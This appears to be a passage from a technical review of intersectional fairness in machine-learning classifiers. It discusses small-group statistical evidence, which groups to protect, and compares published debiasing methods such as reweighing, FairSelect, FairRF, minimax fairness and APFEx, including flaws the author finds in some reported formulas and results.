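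| People with positive labels in the group | Share of groups with a significant gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

*Weighting by group size* also neglects small groups. If the lender collects ten times as much data and the group's share stays the same, the group's size-weighted violation doesn't change, whereas SAFER will eventually respond because the evidence for the group's gap grows.

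A designer can protect smaller groups by requiring less evidence. At the 20% level, the gate opens when √Λ is above 1.28, so the group with three acceptances out of ten would just pass. But with 228 groups, about 46 would pass by chance even if the model treated everyone fairly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved, and reporting its raw gap, its size and the smallest gap detectable in the data.

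Pooling related groups is one way to get more evidence. If the ten people belong to a larger group of 100 with an acceptance rate of 30%, the lender can show that the model treats the larger group badly and correct that group's acceptance rate. This helps the ten only if the model treats them like the other 90. If the model refuses all ten and accepts half of the other 90, the pooled rate is 45%, which doesn't differ significantly from 50%.

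Hierarchical estimates are a compromise between pooling groups and treating them separately:

estimated rate = (acceptances in the small group + k × rate in the larger group) / (size of the small group + k)

Suppose one of the ten gets a loan, the larger group's rate is 30% and k is 20. The estimate is (1 + 20 × 0.30) / 30, or about 23%. If the small group had 1,000 members and a rate of 10%, the estimate would be about 10.4%, because the group's own data would far outweigh the larger group's rate. A hierarchical model can estimate k from the differences between related groups.

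Borrowing information narrows the uncertainty but makes the result depend on the source of that information. Ferrara and colleagues tried something similar by basing their starting assumptions on the training data. For 12 Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65, the interval was −18 to +18 points with neutral starting assumptions and −16 to +1 when they gave the training data the most weight. A little more weight might have changed the result from inconclusive to a violation, even though the test set still contained only 12 men.

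Collecting more data avoids such assumptions, but detecting a small gap takes a lot of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 points from an overall rate of 50%, the lender needs about 47 members of the group. A gap of 10 points requires about 194. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, finding 194 members takes about 19,400 applications, unless the lender can seek out members of the group.

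Auditors can find some unfairness without comparing rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and how a protected attribute could affect the outcome. For example, if a lender's model deducts points for career breaks taken to care for children, an auditor can question that rule even if only ten people from a group have applied.

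### Which groups should count?

Limited data force a designer to choose which groups to protect, and group size is an easy criterion. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small groups should not get a lower standard of fairness, a principle they call minimal justice. They also want fairness to mean the same thing for every group, and rules that give developers no reason to neglect data collection. They do not argue for a particular list of groups to protect.

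How demanding those standards are depends on who has the burden of proof. An optimist presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist presumes the opposite. With three acceptances out of ten, only the optimist would clear the lender. SAFER follows the optimist's rule, since it acts only on evidence of unfairness. Under that rule, a developer who wants to avoid corrections has a reason to collect less data, whereas the pessimist's rule gives them a reason to collect more.

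However, the pessimist's rule is very hard to satisfy. To show with a 95% interval that a group's acceptance rate is within ten points of 50%, the lender needs almost 100 applicants from the group, even if it accepts exactly half of them. For the 2,592 intersections in Himmelreich and colleagues' European example, the lender would need about 250,000 applicants, spread evenly across the groups. A regulator that insisted on the rule could end up prohibiting nearly every model, including fair ones.

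Himmelreich and colleagues sketch a test of whether a model performs well enough for each group. Ferrara and colleagues object that the test relies on large-sample approximations and offers no alternative for small groups. Holding every group to the same standard also doesn't settle which groups to test, and no imperfect classifier can be fair to every conceivable group, as Kearns and colleagues point out.

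Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, describes a dilemma in which a designer can keep adding attributes and splitting groups forever, or stop at an arbitrary point and perhaps repeat the gerrymandering. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work by Wang and colleagues describes a practical version of the problem, in which including too many identities makes the computation intractable and including too few hides important differences.

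Kong proposes starting from oppression instead of from combinations of attributes. She argues that Black women are disadvantaged because racism and sexism together shape their lives, not because they have two particular values in a dataset. This suggests that the lender should prioritise the shortfall for Black women over the one for white men, even though both groups are 20 acceptances short. Her view also gives a reason to stop splitting groups when a further division doesn't correspond to any known form of oppression.

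Critics can reply that somebody still has to decide which forms of oppression count, and that the people with the least influence may be left off the list. A model can also create new patterns of unfairness that nobody would have predicted from history, which a fixed list would miss but an auditor searching many combinations of attributes might find.

A designer could set firm constraints for a short list of groups and search more widely for well-supported gaps elsewhere. The short list has a statistical advantage if the designer chooses it before looking at the results. With four groups, the Bonferroni significance threshold is 1.25% for each, so refusing all ten members of a group would count as a violation, whereas it would not with 1,024 groups.

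## Which method does best when they are compared on the same data?

No method comes first in every comparison. Reweighing, one of the oldest and simplest, does well in the largest comparison described here, while many other methods help on some datasets and do harm on others. Most of the results in earlier sections came from researchers who tested their own method against a few alternatives. Broader comparisons exist, but some have weaknesses that affect the ranking.

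### Eleven methods on five datasets

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 methods to five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, records of 30,000 credit card customers, and two years of an American survey of medical spending. Each dataset had two protected attributes with two values each, which made four intersecting groups. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, from logistic regression to a neural network with five hidden layers, and repeated every experiment 20 times with new random splits.

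They measured the largest gap between any two intersections in acceptance rate, in true-positive rate, and in the average of the true-positive and false-positive rates. Five datasets, four models and three measures make 60 scenarios. The table shows how often each method narrowed the gap, and how often the improvement was both statistically significant and large.

| Method | What it does | Gap narrowed | Large improvement |
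|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | Combines models trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| FairMask | Replaces protected attributes with guesses based on other features | 93.3% | 68.3% |
| Reweighing | Weights examples by group and label | 90.0% | 68.3% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | Changes some decisions after training | 85.0% | 51.7% |
| Prejudice Remover | Adds a penalty to the loss | 75.0% | 53.3% |
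| Disparate Impact Remover | Adjusts feature values within groups | 68.3% | 43.3% |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Changes some decisions, using calibrated scores | 61.7% | 43.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Generates extra training examples | 56.7% | 38.3% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a second network | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | Optimises a chosen fairness measure during training | 28.3% | 16.7% |
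| Reject-option classification | Reverses decisions near the boundary | 6.7% | 0.0% |

MAAT came first, but the four researchers who ran the comparison had also developed it, which makes reweighing's third place more striking. Reweighing narrowed the three gaps by 20% to 26% on average and barely changed accuracy. Most of the gap remained, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 finding that reweighing often leaves a substantial gap.

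When Chen and colleagues corrected for only one attribute, the methods increased unfairness on the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and reject-option classification did so in 85%. When that method corrects for sex, it decides borderline cases in favour of women and against men. Many of those cases are white women and Black men, so the gap by race can widen.

Correcting for a second attribute made little difference to accuracy, which fell by an average of 2.4%, compared with 2.1% for one attribute. But the fall in the F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. The clearest example is Prejudice Remover, which narrowed the acceptance gap by 41.7%, more than any other method. Its accuracy fell by only 1.6%, but its F1 score fell by 10.4%. This could happen if the penalty pushed the models towards predicting the more common label for everybody. On four of the five datasets, more than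 three quarters of people have the same label, so models can do this with little loss of accuracy.

A tool called Fairea tests whether a method does better than that. It replaces a growing share of an ordinary classifier's decisions with the more common answer and records how accuracy and fairness change. Replacing half of them at random halves every gap between groups. A useful method should lose less accuracy than random replacement does for the same gain in fairness. MAAT, FairMask and reweighing passed the test in 77% to 81% of runs, but the average for all 11 methods was 52.4%. In 18.4% of runs, the methods made the classifier both less fair and worse at predicting.

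A reader can apply the same check by hand to the earlier test on Adult, and FairGrad passes it comfortably. FairGrad reduced the worst-off group's gap for a linear model from 15.9 points to 4.9, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.6%. Random replacement would have to override about 69% of decisions to narrow the gap that much, and accuracy would fall to about 78%.

### Good results on invented data, poor results on patients

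*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs 12 fairness methods, alone and in combination, with seven kinds of model. The methods include reweighing, exponentiated gradient, Prejudice Remover and a form of multicalibration. The first tests used synthetic clinical data, in which each dataset had a fault that one of the methods was supposed to correct. Single methods narrowed the equalised-odds gap by 1.8 percentage points on average, and combinations narrowed it by 3.3.

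They then predicted which of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would have a stroke within two years. The groups were the four intersections of race (Black or white) and gender.

| Result on the stroke data | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that narrowed the equalised-odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs that narrowed the demographic-parity gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
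| Average change in the equalised-odds gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Average change in the demographic-parity gap | +6.1 points | +15.9 points |
| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

About three quarters of the runs failed to narrow the gap, and combining methods made the average result worse. Souligne and colleagues stress that some combinations did well. The best one reweighted the data, then trained random forests on balanced samples, and reduced the equalised-odds gap from 6.3 points to 1.4. But the best of many attempts on the same patients will usually look better than it is. If gender and strokes were spread evenly, the test set would contain only about 50 Black women who had a stroke, and chance alone would typically move their detection rate by about 7 points.

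The published tables list only selected successes, and neither exponentiated gradient nor Prejudice Remover is among them, so readers can't tell whether those methods narrowly missed the list or failed badly. One entry also looks wrong, because it lists a combination as cutting a support vector machine's gap by 36.2 points when the baseline table gives that model a gap of only 17.4 points.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the fairness methods. Without any correction, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, ranked patients equally well, with an AUC of 0.824, but the random forest's equalised-odds gap was 6.3 points and XGBoost's was 50.

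### FairRF against FairHOME

d'Aloisio, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, compared their own method with FairHOME, a recent method that combines classifiers trained on altered copies of the data. FairRF trains random forests with different settings and reverses the recorded protected attributes for part of the training data. An evolutionary search keeps the settings that best balance accuracy against the gap in acceptance rates, then varies them for 25 rounds. The designer gets a choice of models, none of which beats another on both goals.

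On Adult, COMPAS and German credit, FairRF produced more results that no competing result beat on both fairness and prediction, whichever pair of measures was used. However, when d'Aloisio and colleagues compare FairRF with a method that returns only one model, they average the scores of FairRF's models, even though a lender would have to use a single one.

One of the two measures of intersectional fairness is also doubtful. The printed formula averages the groups' acceptance rates instead of the gaps between them, so a classifier that rejected everyone would get a perfect score. If the code follows the formula, half of the intersectional results are unreliable.

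None of these three studies includes GroupFair or the auditing game. Yang and colleagues compared those two directly, but they had developed GroupFair themselves. Wang and colleagues ran all five approaches in 2022, as part of a wider study of which groups to include and how to handle small ones. More recent comparisons of GroupFair or the auditing game with reweighing or a penalty would be useful.

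### When a smaller gap helps nobody

A method can do well in these comparisons without making anyone better off. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two models, applied here to people who would repay a loan.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the worst-off group | 50% | 65% |
| Accepted in the best-off group | 60% | 95% |
| Gap | 10 points | 30 points |
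| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Model A is fairer by both the gap and the ratio, although both groups would prefer model B. A designer who moves from model B to model A has levelled down.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm when there are many groups. If accuracy falls by 16 points for only the best-off of 16 equal-sized groups, overall accuracy falls by one point.

Maheshwari and colleagues looked for levelling down on four datasets, each with four protected attributes. The task was to recognise smiles in CelebA and hate speech in Twitter posts. For the other two datasets, it was to predict people's numeracy or anxiety from their written answers. The classifiers were small networks trained on features from larger, frozen ones. The methods included FairGrad, adversarial training, INLP (which removes information about protected attributes from the features) and Fair MixUp (which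 encourages similar predictions for blends of examples from different groups).

The table shows false-positive rates for the best-off and worst-off groups, averaged over five runs. Lower is better for both.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Adversarial | FairGrad | INLP | Fair MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 8% / 36% | 7% / 32% | 14% / 39% | 9% / 34% | 8% / 37% |
| Numeracy | 22% / 50% | 14% / 38% | 19% / 51% | 27% / 52% | 22% / 48% |
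| Anxiety | 27% / 50% | 28% / 53% | 33% / 59% | 27% / 49% | 30% / 61% |
| Twitter | 18% / 47% | 18% / 46% | 19% / 51% | 18% / 38% | 18% / 49% |

On CelebA, FairGrad made mistakes more often in both groups, but its differential fairness score improved from 0.36 to 0.34. Adversarial training helped both groups on CelebA and numeracy. INLP seems to have helped the worst-off group on Twitter, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) fell from 81% to 67%, so it probably missed many more of the posts it was supposed to find.

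Every method levelled down in at least one test by the researchers' strict definition, which counts any case where either the best-off or the worst-off group did worse than under ordinary training. Many of the differences are only one or two points, and results often varied by more than that between runs.

Adding attributes weakened all the methods. On CelebA, the best method improved the worst-off group's result over the ordinary network's by 26 points with one attribute and by 3 points with four.

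Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down comes from mathematical convenience, not from any legal or ethical requirement. They concede that improving a model for the worst-off group can require new data and isn't always possible. Their objection doesn't apply to every loss for a better-off group. If a lender with money for 500 loans accepts more Black women, it has to accept fewer other people, but the additional women who get loans benefit.

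In *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid levelling down by generating training examples for small groups. To create an example of a Black woman, their program can combine the features of a woman and a Black person who have the same label. It learns to combine them so that the generated examples resemble both the small group and the larger groups it belongs to. The researchers compared this method with others, including FairGrad and the penalty of Foulds and colleagues, and report fairer results on the same four datasets with little loss of accuracy.

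### A measure that includes how well the worst-off group does

In their 2023 work, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a new measure, α-intersectional fairness, to make levelling down visible:

score = α × (worst-off group's error) + (1 − α) × (relative term)

A lower score is better. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more importance to how well the worst-off group does. The printed relative term is

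best-off group's error / worst-off group's error

The formula seems to be wrong. The ratio is 1 when the two groups have equal error rates and close to 0 when the best-off group has almost no errors, so the formula gives better scores to wider gaps. Subtracting the ratio from 1 would fix this. One worked example in the paper matches the corrected version, but the results tables match the formula as printed.

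The correction changes the conclusions. For models A and B above, the scores are:

| Version | α | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Corrected | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Corrected | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Corrected | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The corrected measure gives model B the better score only when α is above 0.81. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default and 0.75 when the worst-off group matters most, and at both settings the model that is worse for everyone still scores better. At their default setting, the corrected measure would also rate FairGrad as fairer than the ordinary network on CelebA, the reverse of the published ranking. The error rates in the table above don't depend on the formula, so they are still evidence of levelling down. Reporting the best-off and worst-off groups' rates is simpler and harder to misread than combining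 them into one score.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Another way to avoid rewarding levelling down is to ignore gaps and make the highest group error as low as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, train a classifier for this goal with a game between a learner and an auditor:

1. The auditor gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data, so the first classifier simply minimises the overall error.
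2. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest weighted sum of group error rates.
3. The auditor raises the weights of groups with high error rates, using the same formula as group DRO, the method for large neural networks.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, and the final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

The reductions method uses almost the same updates as the minimax game, but its dual weights penalise gaps between groups. This penalty can become large enough that making mistakes on a better-off group improves the learner's objective. In the minimax game, the weights apply to errors and are never negative, so making a mistake never improves the objective.

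Suppose a designer can choose among four classifiers:

| Classifier | Error, Black women | Error, white men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Equalised | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
| Minimax | 24% | 4% | 20 points |
| Near-minimax | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The minimax rule rejects the equalised classifier, which is worse for both groups than the ordinary one. But it also ranks a classifier with a 20-point gap above the near-minimax classifier, which has a 2-point gap, because the first has an error rate for Black women that is one point lower. Critics can reasonably object that a large gap is unfair in itself. If a lender wrongly refuses Black women six times as often as white men, Black women may fall further behind even though the lender makes fewer mistakes about them than before. Defenders can reply that the near-minimax classifier makes more mistakes about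 both groups.

The minimax goal has another problem when one group's outcomes are hard to predict. If no classifier can get below a 30% error rate for that group, the goal allows every other group's error to rise to 30% too. Diana and colleagues also offer a version that caps every group's error and then minimises the overall error, so reducing the other groups' errors still improves the objective.

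Error rates also combine two kinds of mistake. A lender could have a 20% error rate in each of two groups while refusing good applicants in one and accepting bad risks in the other. To protect good applicants, the designer should instead minimise the highest rate of wrongful refusal in any group.

### How to check a claim of perfect fairness

A classifier that gives everybody the same answer is useless, but it perfectly satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds because its acceptance, true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every group.

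*APFEx* adjusts a model to improve accuracy and fairness together where it can, gives more weight to whichever goal lags behind, and tries random weights when progress stops. In the published results, its intersectional versions had fairness gaps of exactly zero on four of five datasets. The table gives their accuracy, with the variation over ten runs.

| Dataset | Penalty on one fairness measure | Penalty on both measures |
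|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.0% ± 0.1 | 76.1% ± 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 45.8% ± 1.3 | 54.2% ± 1.3 |
| German credit | 68.5% ± 0.0 | 68.5% ± 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 42.4% ± 5.6 | 57.6% ± 5.6 |

In Adult, 76.1% of people have the more common label, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone would get almost exactly these results. On COMPAS and heart disease, the two accuracies add up to 100% and have the same variation, as we would expect if one model always predicted yes and the other always predicted no. The paper describes these results as perfect fairness and does not mention that the models may be giving everyone the same prediction, which is by far the most likely explanation.

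These four results are therefore no evidence that the method can remove intersectional unfairness from a useful classifier. The CelebA result is better evidence. The version that penalised both measures was 84.9% accurate on that dataset, one point below the ordinary model, with gaps of 0.6 points in true-positive rates and 2.5 points in acceptance rates.

Four checks will catch most cases of this kind:

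- Compare the accuracy with the share of people in the test data who have the more common label.
- Look for each group's acceptance rate, not just the gap. Rates of 0% or 100% in every group mean that the classifier isn't distinguishing between people.
- Look for balanced accuracy. It is always 50% for a classifier that gives everyone the same answer.
- Ask whether an exact zero is plausible. If a lender accepts people from two groups of 100 independently with a probability of 50%, the chance of accepting exactly the same number from each is about 6%. The chance of this happening in ten separate runs is less than one in a trillion.

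### Why do the rankings disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of fairness measure. The table shows the average change in the largest gap for four of the methods Chen and colleagues tested.

| Method | Acceptance rate | True-positive rate | Average of true- and false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice Remover | −41.7% | −6.9% | −13.1% |
| FairMask | −22.2% | −32.0% | −34.9% |
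| Reweighing | −20.0% | −22.8% | −25.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −3.7% | +57.5% | +48.6% |

Prejudice Remover is the best of the four on acceptance rates but third best on the other two measures. Researchers can therefore influence which method wins by choosing the measure, as in the comparison that judged SAFER by the quantity it was designed to reduce. The result also depends on how changes are averaged. Fair-SMOTE narrowed the acceptance gap by 0.4 percentage points on average, but the gap's average percentage change was an increase of 15.2%, because a small absolute increase is a large percentage increase when the original gap was small.

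Tuning also affects the result. In the levelling-down study, the ordinary network could train on equal numbers from every group if that improved its results. That option made it a strong baseline, which partly explains why the fairness methods added so little. Chen and colleagues mostly used standard settings. FairRF starts with 50 candidate models and searches for 25 rounds, so comparing it with a method that gets one attempt would be unfair.

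The usual datasets also have weaknesses. Adult comes from the 1994 American census, and its task, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, doesn't correspond to a real decision. COMPAS covers one county in Florida, and its labels depend on whether the authorities caught someone reoffending, which may reflect unequal policing. Researchers often reduce race to two values, such as white and non-white, which hides differences among the merged groups. Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets they used leave out people of mixed heritage and people who are neither male nor female.

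Many test sets are also too small to compare intersecting groups reliably. The heart disease data contain 303 patients, and *APFEx* used 15% of them, or about 45 people, for testing. Three two-valued attributes would divide them into eight groups averaging five or six people. For one version of the method, the gap in true-positive rates averaged 54 percentage points and varied by 42 points between runs. In the stroke study, an ordinary decision tree had an equalised-odds gap of 100 points, so its true-positive or false-positive rate was 0% in one group and 100% in another. At least one group probably contained very few patients who counted towards that rate.

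Results can change even between two versions of the same dataset. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on two successive years of the medical spending survey, which had the same number of features and almost the same number of people. When the methods corrected only for sex, they increased unfairness by race in 74.2% of scenarios in one year and 48.5% in the next.
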